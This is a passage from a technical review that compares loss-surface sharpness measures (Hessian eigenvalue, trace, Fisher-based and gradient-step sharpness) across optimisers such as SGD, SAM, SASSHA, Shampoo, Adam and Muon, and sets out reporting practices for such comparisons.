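Da Silva and colleagues therefore define geodesic sharpness, which treats all equivalent weights as one point. It uses a measure of step length that respects the symmetry, and it follows curved paths instead of straight lines. Keeping only the first-order part of those paths gives the existing adaptive measures. On 72 image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, the rank correlation with the generalisation gap was −0.41 for adaptive sharpness and −0.71 for geodesic sharpness. On 35 language models fine-tuned from BERT, it was 0.06 and 0.38. Geodesic sharpness had the stronger correlation in both cases, but sharper image classifiers tended to have smaller gaps, while sharper language models tended to have larger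 ones. Removing more of the ambiguity evidently did not make low sharpness a reliable sign of good generalisation.

Zhang and colleagues rely on reparametrisation invariance to derive bounds from Rényi sharpness. Dividing each eigenvalue of one layer's Hessian by the trace cancels a scale factor shared by all the layer's weights, but not factors that differ between neurons. For example, if the layer's Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 1, doubling the first weight and halving the matching weight in the next layer changes the entries to 0.25 and 1. Their shares of the trace go from 50% each to 20% and 80%, so the entropy falls.

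### Fisher-based sharpness

Another remedy compares the loss curvature with how strongly the weights affect the predictions. The Fisher information matrix G is the average of ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to a label. It measures how much the output probabilities change after a small step. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as

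S_R = tr(G⁻¹H)

where H is the Hessian again. Rescaling the weights turns G into DGD and H into DHD. The factors cancel inside the trace, because (DGD)⁻¹(DHD) = D⁻¹(G⁻¹H)D. The same argument works for any smooth, invertible change of weights at a minimum.

However, G has no inverse in exactly the networks the objection concerns. Along a direction that leaves the function unchanged, the log-probabilities don't change either, so G is zero there. In the two-weight product, if the output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, G is [[b², ab], [ab, a²]], whose determinant is zero. At the minimum, G equals the Hessian, so even if one leaves out the direction without curvature, the measure is 1 at every minimum and only counts the curved directions.

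As a practical substitute, Ahmed and colleagues estimate only the diagonals of H and G, add a small damping constant to each diagonal entry of G, and sum the ratios of H's entries to G's. They state that invariance is exact with the true Fisher matrix and only approximate with their estimator. When they rescaled a network's layers, the estimate still changed, but much less than the ordinary trace.

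They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and with Adam, both with batches of 128, and averaged over three random seeds:

| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Hessian trace | Fisher-based sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.3% | 825.7 | 386,247 |
| Adam | 79.4% | 1,157.7 | 226,738 |

Adam's solution is 40% sharper than SGD's by the trace, but SGD's is 70% sharper by the Fisher-based measure. Ahmed and colleagues caution that the values are not directly comparable across optimisers, because Adam's rescaling changes the geometry in which it seeks flat solutions. They suggest replacing G with Adam's running average of squared gradients. The Fisher-based value depends only on the final weights, so their caution is about how to interpret it.

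The other results give little reason to prefer Fisher-based sharpness to the trace. On handwritten digits, it was about 500 times the trace in every configuration, so the two measures ranked the networks identically. Ahmed and colleagues attribute such proportionality to a nearly uniform Fisher matrix. A damping constant larger than most of the matrix's entries would have the same effect and would also remove the invariance. Their generalisation bound, as printed, falls when Fisher-based sharpness rises, which contradicts their conclusion that flatter minima generalise better.

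### Data, loss and batch normalisation

Sharpness is a property of a loss surface, which depends on the data used to compute the loss. Many training runs augment their images with random cropping and flipping, and measuring one network on augmented images and another on the originals would compare two different surfaces. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only networks with the same architecture, and always measure sharpness on the same training points without augmentation, even if the networks were trained with it.

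A sharpness reading also depends on the number of data points and on the size of the groups that share a perturbation, as in m-sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues used 2,048 training images in groups of 256 for the CLIP models.

If the loss includes the weight-decay penalty, the penalty hardly affects λmax but can make up most of the trace. A penalty of ½γ‖w‖² adds γ to every eigenvalue. With γ = 0.0005 and the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, λmax rises by 0.0005 and the trace by 5,500.

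The sharpness of a network with batch normalisation can differ between training and evaluation mode. Training mode normalises with the mean and variance of the current batch, and evaluation mode uses averages stored during training. Suppose a weight w multiplies inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, normalisation divides the result by its standard deviation s, and the loss on an input of 1 is ½(w/s − 1)². In training mode, s is always |w|, so the loss is the same for every positive w and the curvature is zero. In evaluation mode with w = s = 2, s stays at 2 when w changes, and the curvature is 0.25. Training mode describes the loss surface that the optimiser moved on, and evaluation mode describes the network that people will use. Either can be the right choice, but a comparison should use the same mode throughout.

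### Confident predictions

Under cross-entropy, λmax falls as a network becomes more confident, and Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness falls too. For example, if a two-class classifier has one weight w and its loss on a correctly classified example is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, and the rescaled curvature is w²p(1 − p).

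| w | p | Curvature | Rescaled curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 | 0.021 |

Rescaling the Hessian does not help because these are different functions that give the same decisions but different probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead divide the logits, the network's outputs before the softmax, by their standard deviation across the classes. The two logits in the example can be written as w/2 and −w/2, which become 1 and −1 for every positive w. This makes networks with different training losses easier to compare, but a measure that excludes confidence no longer describes the loss that the optimiser minimised.

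### Radius and checkpoint

A fixed radius ρ affects networks with different weights differently. A step of 0.1 can reduce the weight b = 0.1 to zero but barely changes a weight of 10. Adaptive measures express the radius relative to the weights. For their ImageNet comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues let each weight change by at most 0.2% of its size, and they repeated their measurements at a range of radii. Cheng and colleagues found that the perturbation scale usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue, so a paper that reports both Hessian measures at only one radius has probably varied the less important choice.

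The checkpoint can change the result as much as the optimiser does. On handwritten digits, Ahmed and colleagues recorded these Hessian traces for one random seed:

| Epoch | SGD, batches of 32 | Adam, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.8 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The networks trained with SGD and Adam were equally sharp at epoch 5, but at epoch 20 the Adam network was 15 times sharper. Test accuracy changed little, from 97.9% to 98.5% for SGD and from 98.0% to 98.1% for Adam. Growing confidence may explain much of the fall in sharpness under SGD. On CIFAR-10, the trace under SGD rose instead, from 680 at epoch 5 to 822 at epoch 30.

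A badly trained network can also look flat. In the same study, raising SGD's learning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the Fisher-based sharpness from 386,314 to 95,287, but test accuracy fell from 80.7% to 60.9%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a failure to converge.

Learning-rate decay can increase λmax while decreasing δL_grad. It raises the limit on λmax, and it lets the weights settle closer to a minimum, which shrinks the slope term of δL_grad.

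### What to hold fixed and report

A comparison of optimisers should use the same architecture, the same training points without augmentation and the same number of points per perturbation. It must also use the same loss, with or without the weight-decay penalty, and the same batch-normalisation mode. The networks should have similar training losses, since otherwise a difference in fit can be mistaken for a difference in curvature.

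Some things cannot be equal, because they are part of what the optimisers do. For each network, a paper should therefore report:

- the training loss and the length of the remaining gradient at the checkpoint
- the norm of the weights, preferably layer by layer
- the learning rate at the checkpoint, its schedule and the weight decay
- the sharpness with and without rescaling by weight size, at several radii for the measures that depend on one
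- the number of power-iteration rounds, trace probes or random directions, and the spread over training seeds

Sweeping each optimiser's learning rate, as Cohen and colleagues did for Adam and momentum, gives more information than a single setting.

One can test how much a sharpness reading depends on the scale of the weights by multiplying one layer of a trained ReLU network by 10, including its biases, dividing the next layer's weights by 10, and measuring again. If there is no normalisation between the two layers, the predictions are unchanged up to rounding, so any change in the reading beyond rounding error comes from the weights' scale. Testing one network takes little computation compared with training it, and the result is worth reporting with the sharpness values.

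## Second-order optimisers, SGD and SAM compared on the measures

Shin and colleagues investigated why approximate second-order optimisers often do worse on new data than SGD. They suspected that these optimisers reach sharper solutions, so they computed all four measures on the same trained networks. On their main example, a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100, all four measures rank five optimisers in the same order. However, the measures differ greatly in how much sharper one solution is than another, and on some other networks their rankings differ from each other or don't match accuracy.

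### Training and tuning

Shin and colleagues trained the ResNet-32 for 160 epochs on batches of 256 images, with random cropping and flipping. They used plain cross-entropy loss and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 80 and 120.

Each optimiser was tuned separately. All of them had the same seven values of weight decay, from 0.000001 to 0.001, but the other settings differed. Shampoo's grid also had 18 learning rates and five values of a damping constant, for a total of 630 combinations. SASSHA's had four learning rates and four perturbation radii, for a total of 112. Shampoo's poor results are therefore unlikely to come from a lack of tuning.

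Learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.3 for SGD and from 0.004 to 1.5 for Shampoo, so the best values may have differed by orders of magnitude. Learning rate and weight decay both change sharpness readings, so the comparison is between tuned optimisers and doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule.

They measured sharpness using power iteration, Hutchinson's estimator and a radius ρ of 0.1. Their definitions do not specify the number of probes or random directions, the batch, or the batch-normalisation mode.

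### How SASSHA works

One SASSHA update has four steps:

1. Compute the minibatch gradient and move the weights a distance ρ along it, as SAM does.
2. Compute the gradient at the new point and add it to a running average.
3. At every tenth update, estimate the Hessian's diagonal at the new point with random probes. Take absolute values, add them to a second running average, and take the square root.
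4. Divide the averaged gradient by these square roots, entry by entry, and apply the resulting step to the original weights.

The square root prevents very large steps. Seeking flat regions pushes the diagonal entries towards zero, and dividing the gradient by an entry of 0.0001 would multiply it by 10,000, while dividing by the entry's square root multiplies it by only 100. When Shin and colleagues removed the square root, training diverged in most runs.

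SASSHA minimises the loss after a step along the gradient, which equals L + δL_grad for the minibatch. The step's radius during training was between 0.1 and 0.25, close to the 0.1 used to measure δL_grad. SASSHA and SAM therefore both train for nearly the same thing that δL_grad measures, so a low λmax or trace is stronger evidence that either optimiser found a flat solution.

A variant, M-SASSHA, needs one gradient per update instead of two, because in step 1 it moves the weights along the running average of past gradients.

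### Five optimisers on ResNet-32

The table gives the results for CIFAR-100, with the spread between runs. Loss and accuracy refer to validation images.

| Optimiser | λmax | Trace | δL_grad | δL_avg | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASSHA | 107 ± 40 | 1,870 ± 650 | 0.238 ± 0.088 | 0.00065 ± 0.00086 | 0.961 ± 0.005 | 72.14 ± 0.16 |
| SGD | 265 ± 25 | 7,290 ± 300 | 0.703 ± 0.132 | 0.00131 ± 0.00103 | 1.260 ± 0.001 | 69.32 ± 0.19 |
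| AdaHessian | 11,992 ± 5,779 | 46,940 ± 17,600 | 4.119 ± 1.136 | 0.0125 ± 0.0061 | 1.377 ± 0.070 | 68.06 ± 0.22 |
| Sophia-H | 22,797 ± 10,857 | 68,150 ± 20,190 | 8.130 ± 3.082 | 0.0192 ± 0.0064 | 1.463 ± 0.022 | 67.76 ± 0.37 |
| Shampoo | 436,374 ± 9,017 | 6,823,340 ± 664,650 | 73.27 ± 12.51 | 49,307 ± 56,980 | 1.386 ± 0.010 | 64.08 ± 0.46 |

All four measures increase from the top row to the bottom row. The ranges for AdaHessian and Sophia-H overlap on all four, so their order is uncertain. The ranges for SASSHA and SGD overlap on δL_avg but are well apart on the other three measures.

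λmax and the trace agree, which is unsurprising because λmax varies much more across these networks than the ratio of trace to λmax does. Sophia-H's λmax is 86 times SGD's, while the ratio varies only about ninefold, from 3.0 for Sophia-H to 27.5 for SGD.

The measures disagree much more about size. Dividing each value by SGD's gives:

| Optimiser | λmax | Trace | δL_grad | δL_avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
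| SASSHA | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| AdaHessian | 45 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Sophia-H | 86 | 9.3 | 12 | 15 |
| Shampoo | 1,650 | 940 | 104 | 38 million |

Sophia-H's solution is 86 times sharper than SGD's by λmax but only nine times sharper by the trace. Its top eigenvalue is a third of its trace, compared with 4% for SGD, so much of the extra sharpness lies in very few directions. Shampoo's top eigenvalue is 6% of its trace, so its extra curvature is spread over many more directions. This is why both Hessian measures are around a thousand times SGD's.

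### Checking the loss differences against the Hessian

Shin and colleagues did not compare their loss differences with their Hessian measures, but the Taylor formulas allow it. At ρ = 0.1, curvature can add at most ½ρ²λmax, or 0.005 λmax, to δL_grad. The average loss increase should be about ρ² tr(H)/(2n), where n is about 470,000 for a ResNet-32. The predictions below are calculated from the published eigenvalues and traces and do not appear in the paper.

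| Optimiser | Largest curvature term | Reported δL_grad | Predicted δL_avg | Reported δL_avg | Reported ÷ predicted δL_avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASSHA | 0.54 | 0.238 | 0.000020 | 0.00065 | 33 |
| SGD | 1.3 | 0.703 | 0.000078 | 0.00131 | 17 |
| AdaHessian | 60 | 4.119 | 0.00050 | 0.0125 | 25 |
| Sophia-H | 114 | 8.130 | 0.00073 | 0.0192 | 26 |
| Shampoo | 2,182 | 73.27 | 0.073 | 49,307 | 680,000 |

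The reported δL_grad is below the largest curvature term in every row, so the two are consistent. It is about half that term for SASSHA and SGD, but only 7% of it for AdaHessian and Sophia-H and 3% for Shampoo.

Two explanations are plausible. The gradients of the second-order solutions may be poorly aligned with the direction of highest curvature, or a step of 0.1 may be too long for the quadratic approximation, since real losses often rise more slowly than a quadratic farther out. Along the top eigenvector, the approximation predicts a rise of 1 after a step of 0.087 for SGD, 0.009 for Sophia-H and 0.002 for Shampoo, so a step of 0.1 is moderate for SGD but very long for Shampoo. Measuring at a much smaller radius, with steps both ways along the gradient to cancel the slope, would distinguish the two explanations.

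The reported δL_avg is too high for every optimiser, by a factor of 17 to 33 for all except Shampoo. Noise could explain the discrepancy if it appeared only with SGD, but is less likely to explain similar factors in so many networks. For a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, the factor is 24 to 35 for SGD, SAM, SASSHA, M-SASSHA and Sophia-H.

A systematic difference in the method would explain this better. For example, if the code scaled the noise separately for each layer, every layer would receive its own step of length 0.1. If all layers had the same average curvature, this would multiply the loss increase by the number of layers, which is 32 in a ResNet-32. Computing the Hessian and the loss differences in different batch-normalisation modes could also produce a discrepancy. Both explanations are conjectures.

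The quadratic approximation cannot explain Shampoo's reported average rise of 49,307, which is 23 times the largest rise it allows for any step of this length. The spread is larger than the mean, so a few extreme cases probably account for most of the average.

Very small weights might explain why Shampoo's λmax is about 1,600 times SGD's. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, making the weights 40 times smaller multiplies their curvature by 1,600 without changing the function. A random step would also be large relative to such small weights. In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses stored averages that no longer fit the perturbed layer, so the normalised output could become far too large, and the error could grow from layer to layer. Weight norms would help to test this, but the sharpness tables don't include them.

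### Accuracy and validation loss

The sharper an optimiser's solution, the lower its accuracy, which ranges from 72.14% for SASSHA to 64.08% for Shampoo. However, the size of the difference in sharpness does not reliably predict the size of the difference in accuracy. SGD has 2.5 times the λmax of SASSHA and 2.8 points lower accuracy, while AdaHessian has 45 times the λmax of SGD but only 1.3 points lower accuracy.

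The optimisers rank differently on validation loss. Shampoo is by far the sharpest and the least accurate, but its validation loss of 1.386 is below Sophia-H's 1.463 and about the same as AdaHessian's. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network that makes more mistakes with less confidence can have a lower loss.

SAM's results also show that networks with similar accuracy can have different validation losses. On this network, SAM has a λmax of 123, a trace of 2,630 and an accuracy of 71.99%, all close to SASSHA's values, but its validation loss is 0.512, about half of SASSHA's.

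Adding the SAM step to an existing second-order optimiser is a more direct test than comparing different optimisers. When Shin and colleagues added it to Sophia-H, accuracy rose from 67.76% to 71.31% on the ResNet-32 but only from 79.35% to 80.15% on a wide residual network (WRN-28-10). They did not report the sharpness of these solutions, so the results are evidence that the SAM step helps, but not that lower sharpness caused the gains.

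### Other image networks

Shin and colleagues repeated the measurements on a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, and a small language model. They call δL_grad "worst-case sharpness" here, although a step along the gradient need not be the one that increases the loss most. They write that the same trend holds on these workloads, but this is only partly true.

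Shampoo's solutions are the sharpest by all four measures on every image network, and also the least accurate. Whether AdaHessian or Sophia-H is sharper depends on the network. On the ResNet-20, AdaHessian is sharper than Sophia-H by λmax, the trace and δL_avg, but flatter by δL_grad. AdaHessian's λmax on this network has a spread of 29,932, which is larger than its mean of 23,048.

On a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, SASSHA finds a slightly flatter solution than SGD by λmax (47 against 56) and the Hessian trace, and a much flatter one by δL_grad. Its solution is sharper by δL_avg (0.00071 against 0.00020), and the spreads do not overlap.

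The wide network gives the clearest exception to the link between sharpness and accuracy:

| Optimiser, WRN-28-10 | λmax | Trace | δL_grad | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 9 | 230 | 0.841 | 82.56 |
| SGD | 18 | 660 | 1.984 | 80.06 |
| SASSHA | 84 | 2,030 | 4.540 | 83.54 |
| M-SASSHA | 2,257 | 30,400 | 4.599 | 81.53 |
| Sophia-H | 3,419 | 13,570 | 5.073 | 79.35 |
| AdaHessian | 35,119 | 139,530 | 6.745 | 76.92 |
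| Shampoo | 102,129 | 1,459,090 | 483 | 74.06 |

SASSHA's solution is 4.7 times sharper than SGD's by λmax and 3.1 times sharper by the trace, but 3.5 points more accurate. M-SASSHA's solution is 125 times sharper than SGD's by λmax and 1.5 points more accurate. On each of the four image networks, M-SASSHA is sharper than SGD by all four measures and more accurate by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

SAM has a lower λmax and trace than SASSHA on three of the four image networks, which is also less favourable to SASSHA than the paper's claim that it consistently finds flatter minima. SAM's accuracy on the wide network is 82.56% in the sharpness results but 83.14% in the main results, so the two figures may come from different runs.

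The δL_grad values on the wide network do not measure curvature well. For SGD, the curvature term is at most 0.005 × 18 = 0.09, far below the reported 1.984, and a remaining slope cannot make up the difference. If the loss is quadratic and never negative, the gradient's length is at most √(2λmaxL), since otherwise a step downhill would take the loss below zero. For a training loss of 0.01, this limit is 0.6, so δL_grad is at most 0.15. Even if the network were guessing among the 100 classes, with a loss of ln 100 = 4.6, δL_grad could not exceed 1.4. Either the real loss rises much faster than the quadratic approximation within the radius, or the eigenvalues and loss differences were computed on different surfaces, for example because of different batch-normalisation modes.

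Saturation also seems to affect δL_grad. The values for SASSHA and M-SASSHA, 4.540 and 4.599, are almost equal to the loss of a network that guesses at random. A step of 0.1 along the gradient apparently leaves both networks no better than chance, so their δL_grad values hardly differ, although their λmax values differ by a factor of 27.

### A small language model

For a scaled-down GPT-1 trained on the text dataset Wikitext-2, the same solution is no longer the sharpest on all four measures. Language models are usually scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

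| Optimiser | λmax | Trace | δL_grad | δL_avg | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASSHA | 79 | 14,500 | 0.221 | 0.003 | 4.808 | 122.4 |
| M-SASSHA | 145 | 13,230 | 0.379 | 0.003 | 5.259 | 125.0 |
| Sophia-H | 319 | 55,170 | 0.824 | 0.013 | 5.077 | 157.6 |
| AdamW | 836 | 31,610 | 1.642 | 0.007 | 5.072 | 175.1 |
| AdaHessian | 13,141 | 46,360 | 0.289 | 0.009 | 7.231 | 407.7 |

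The network trained with AdaHessian is the sharpest by λmax, the one trained with Sophia-H by the trace and δL_avg, and the one trained with AdamW by δL_grad. The trace and δL_avg rank the optimisers in the same order, as expected for networks of equal size, except that SASSHA and M-SASSHA tie on δL_avg.

λmax ranks the five optimisers exactly as perplexity does, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks. Shin and colleagues took the perplexities for AdamW and AdaHessian from a 2024 paper by Gomes and colleagues. Perplexity is normally the exponential of the average loss. That relation holds for SASSHA, since e^4.808 is 122.5, but M-SASSHA's loss would give 192 instead of 125, and AdaHessian's would give about 1,380 instead of 408. Ranked by validation loss, M-SASSHA is second worst, although it is one of the two flattest by the Hessian measures.

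### Why second-order optimisers can stay at sharp solutions

Gradient descent cannot stay at a minimum whose λmax exceeds 2/η, but Newton's method can. It divides the step along each eigenvector by the curvature, so each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − η at any curvature. A minimum with a curvature of 400,000 is therefore as stable as one with a curvature of 4. Shin and colleagues state more generally on their conference poster that optimisers whose preconditioner approximates the inverse Hessian impose no constraint on sharpness.

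For SASSHA, they derive a limit on the top eigenvalue a of the average Hessian:

a(1 + ρa) ≤ 2ε/η

where ε is a small constant in the optimiser's divisor. The radius ρ tightens this limit. If 2ε/η were 100, for instance, a could be at most 100 without the SAM step, but at most 27 with ρ = 0.1.

SASSHA's square root may also limit curvature by itself. For a single weight with curvature a, dividing the gradient by √a means each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − η√a, which is stable only if a is below 4/η². At η = 0.15, one of the learning rates in SASSHA's grid, this limit is 178. When the learning rate falls by a factor of 100, the limit rises ten-thousandfold, so it could restrain the curvature only early in training.

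Stability explains why an optimiser can remain at a sharp solution, but not why training reaches one. Training may reach sharp solutions because curvature tends to rise along the way, as Cohen and colleagues observed with gradient descent. The argument fits AdaHessian and Sophia-H better than Shampoo, which found the sharpest solutions but builds its preconditioner from past gradients, not from the Hessian.

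### SAM and weight averaging

SAM lowered both Hessian measures relative to SGD on all four image networks that Shin and colleagues tested. Its λmax was 46% to 80% of SGD's. On CIFAR-10, its δL_grad was only about a fifth of SGD's, as expected, because SAM's inner step uses this quantity.

Weight averaging aims to find flat solutions with less computation than SAM. It runs an ordinary optimiser and, late in training, keeps a running average of the weights. When these weights lie near the edge of a valley in the loss, their average tends to be closer to the middle than any single point. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared weight averaging with SAM from the same initial weights, and also averaged the weights that SAM passed through. The comparison used a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, with SGD as the baseline, and a graph network that summarises Python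 code, with Adam as the baseline.

| | Baseline | Weight averaging | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, λmax | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Wide network, accuracy (%) | 80.93 | 82.55 | 82.75 | 83.17 |
| Graph network, λmax | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
| Graph network, F1 score (%) | 15.73 | 16.56 | 16.30 | 16.83 |

On the wide network, accuracy rises as λmax falls. On the graph network, weight averaging leaves λmax unchanged but improves the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than SAM does. SAM with weight averaging finds the flattest solution and performs best on both networks.

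Kaddour and colleagues' λmax values differ greatly from those of Shin and colleagues, who report 18 for SGD and 9 for SAM on the same architecture and dataset. This may be partly because Kaddour and colleagues computed λmax separately on each training batch and took the median, which tends to give larger values than using the full dataset. The two studies also used different training settings. The ratio of SGD's λmax to SAM's is much more consistent, at 2.8 for Kaddour and colleagues and 2.0 for Shin and colleagues.

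SAM's solution had a low λmax but was not flat on every side. Kaddour and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line through SAM's solution and the baseline's. The loss a tenth of the way towards the baseline was about twice the loss at the same distance in the opposite direction. For weight averaging, the two losses were about equal. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that SAM finds a better valley but keeps moving back and forth inside it, so its last step can end near a steep side. Averaging SAM's weights removed most of the difference between the two losses.

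Second derivatives cannot detect this kind of asymmetry. For example, t² + 2t³ has the same curvature at t = 0 as t², but it rises to 0.056 at t = 0.2 and only to 0.024 at t = −0.2. The average loss increase also misses it, because it gives equal weight to opposite directions. Gradient-direction sharpness tests just one side, so it detects the steep side only if the gradient points there.

On the graph network, Kaddour and colleagues found that SAM had stopped at a saddle point with a much higher training loss than the baseline, although SAM's F1 score was better. λmax does not reveal a saddle because it is the largest eigenvalue, and a saddle is identified by negative eigenvalues. Averaged SAM did not end at that saddle.

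## Muon and Adam compared on the measures

Three studies from 2026 measured curvature in networks trained with Muon, and their results differ. On 3D shapes, Muon's solutions were many times sharper than Adam's. In a language model, curvature was lower along Muon's steps than along Adam's. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the learning-rate schedule.

### What Muon does to an update

Every matrix M has a singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which give the strength of M in each of its principal directions. Muon takes a layer's momentum matrix, keeps U and V, sets every non-zero singular value to about one, and moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ. If the momentum is [[3, 0], [0, 0.1]], SGD moves the weights 30 times as far in one direction as in the other, while Muon moves them by η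 in both. Muon avoids computing the decomposition by applying a matrix polynomial, usually five times. Each application maps every singular value σ to aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵, and together they bring the values close to one.

The length of a Muon step depends on the learning rate η and the rank of the matrix, but not on the size of the gradient. For a 768 × 768 matrix of full rank, the step length is about 28η.

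### Sharper and more accurate on 3D shapes

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three architectures, EGNN, PointNet and DGCNN, on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 3D shapes represented as sets of points. EGNN is equivariant, meaning that rotating or shifting the input transforms its internal features to match. PointNet ignores the order of the points, and DGCNN links each point to its neighbours. For each optimiser, they searched over learning rates and weight decays, then trained four networks with different random seeds. They estimated λmax by power iteration and the trace with random-sign probes, on a fixed subset of the data.

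| Network | Accuracy, Adam (%) | Accuracy, Muon (%) | λmax, Adam | λmax, Muon | Trace, Adam | Trace, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9 | 82.1 | 27.1 | 128.8 | 402 | 1,473 |
| PointNet | 84.5 | 87.2 | 32.8 | 714.5 | 483 | 7,362 |
| DGCNN | 87.1 | 89.1 | 12.1 | 136.2 | 184 | 1,219 |

Muon's λmax is 4.75 to 21.8 times Adam's, and its trace is 3.7 to 15.3 times Adam's. Muon is still more accurate on all three networks, and its accuracy gain is largest on EGNN, where curvature increases least. The direction of highest curvature accounts for about 7% of the trace under Adam and 9% to 11% under Muon, so Muon's extra curvature is somewhat more concentrated.

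The Hessian figures come from one checkpoint per optimiser and network, the one with accuracy closest to the average of the four seeds. They therefore don't show the variation between seeds, which can be large for λmax. A factor of 4.75 on one network could be partly due to chance, but the difference is in the same direction on all three networks.

Stupariu and Manolache also plotted the loss over two-dimensional slices through the weights. Around the PointNet and DGCNN checkpoints, the contours were irregular for Adam and smooth for Muon. For EGNN, they were smooth for both optimisers, although λmax differed almost fivefold between them. Such plots usually follow two random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to the top eigenvector, so the smooth contours don't contradict the high eigenvalues. Stupariu and Manolache treat the plots as qualitative.

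They suggest, as a plausible but untested hypothesis, that Muon is more accurate because its updates steer training towards more favourable regions. They found that Muon's weight matrices spread their strength over more singular directions than Adam's in most layers, but did not show that this causes the higher accuracy.

A later experiment supports an explanation based on step sizes rather than flatness. In many equivariant networks, a layer consists of several weight blocks that share one learning rate, and Adam's updates to these blocks can have very different sizes. In *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate*, Manolache and Niepert (2026) divided each of Adam's block updates by its largest singular value, so that the learning rate set the size of every block's step. In their widest network on a synthetic task, this lowered Adam's test loss from 0.230 to 0.178, below Muon's 0.224. On molecular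 and particle simulations, it generally improved Adam and closed part of the gap to Muon. PointNet and DGCNN have no such blocks, so this doesn't explain their gains.

### Less curvature along the steps in a language model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, measured curvature along each optimiser's update instead of in the steepest direction. They trained a language model with 124 million weights on web text and chose each optimiser's learning rate by grid search. Every 500 steps, they used the second-order Taylor expansion to split the effect of the next update into a gain from the slope and a penalty from curvature. Muon learns faster, so they compared the optimisers at equal validation loss rather than equal step counts.

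The slope gains were similar, but Muon's curvature penalty was clearly smaller. The penalty is half the squared length of the update times the curvature along it (the directional sharpness). The squared lengths were nearly equal, while the curvature along Adam's update was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's. Smaller steps therefore don't explain Muon's smaller penalty in this experiment. Muon's actual loss decrease was slightly larger than the second-order expansion predicts, so higher-order terms may also help it.

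However, each optimiser followed its own path, so the ratio of 1.76 may reflect Muon's update avoiding steep directions, Muon passing through a flatter region, or both. Pan and Li avoided this problem by computing all the updates at the same weights.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether uneven data widens the gap between Adam and Muon. They trained a model with 9 million weights on artificial sentences and varied how strongly common words dominated. From the most even to the most uneven data, directional sharpness rose from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam and from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon, as multiples of Muon's value on the most even data. The difference between them grew by a factor of 1.8, but their ratio grew only from 1.63 to 1.90.

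Their theory explains how Muon can avoid curvature. It treats the loss as quadratic and assumes that the gradient is strongest along a few steep directions. For example, suppose that ten directions match the singular directions of the weight matrix. One has curvature 100 and a gradient component of 3, and each of the other nine has curvature 1 and a gradient component of 1.

| | Gradient descent | Muon |
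|---|---|---|
| Share of the squared step in the steep direction | 50% | 10% |
| Curvature along the step | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| Loss decrease with the best step length | 0.18 | 0.66 |

On the same surface, with a λmax of 100, gradient descent puts half of its squared step length into the steep direction. Muon puts only a tenth there because it moves equally far in all ten directions.

The proof covers gradient descent and Muon without momentum, not Adam. Wang and colleagues justify using gradient descent in place of Adam by showing that the two behave similarly on quadratic problems of this kind. But Pan and Li found that on a real transformer, the curvature along Adam's update was only 3% of that along SGD's. The theory is therefore a better explanation of why Muon should beat gradient descent than of its factor of 1.76 over Adam.

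### A verdict that depends on the schedule

Čović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 16 epochs. They tuned each optimiser with an automated search of 128 to 512 trials, then made 64 runs with it at a fixed learning rate and again with a rate that fell linearly. Of the two versions of Muon they used, the normalised one rescales each weight matrix to a fixed length before every update, and the decoupled one uses ordinary weight decay. The table gives averages. Adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation to the size of each weight, is in hundredths.

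| Schedule | Optimiser | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | λmax | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon, normalised | 97 | 90 | 69 | 0.82 |
| Fixed | Muon, decoupled | 98 | 90 | 58 | 0.96 |
| Fixed | SGD | 87 | 80 | 62 | 2.06 |
| Fixed | Adam | 91 | 87 | 134 | 1.93 |
| Linear decay | Muon, normalised | 100 | 94 | 45 | 0.71 |
| Linear decay | Muon, decoupled | 100 | 93 | 13 | 0.70 |
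| Linear decay | SGD | 98 | 92 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Linear decay | Adam | 99 | 92 | 105 | 0.56 |

At a fixed learning rate, Muon has less than half the adaptive sharpness of SGD or Adam, but with linear decay it has the highest of the three. The ranking reverses because decay cuts SGD's adaptive sharpness by a factor of six and Adam's by more than three, but barely changes that of normalised Muon.

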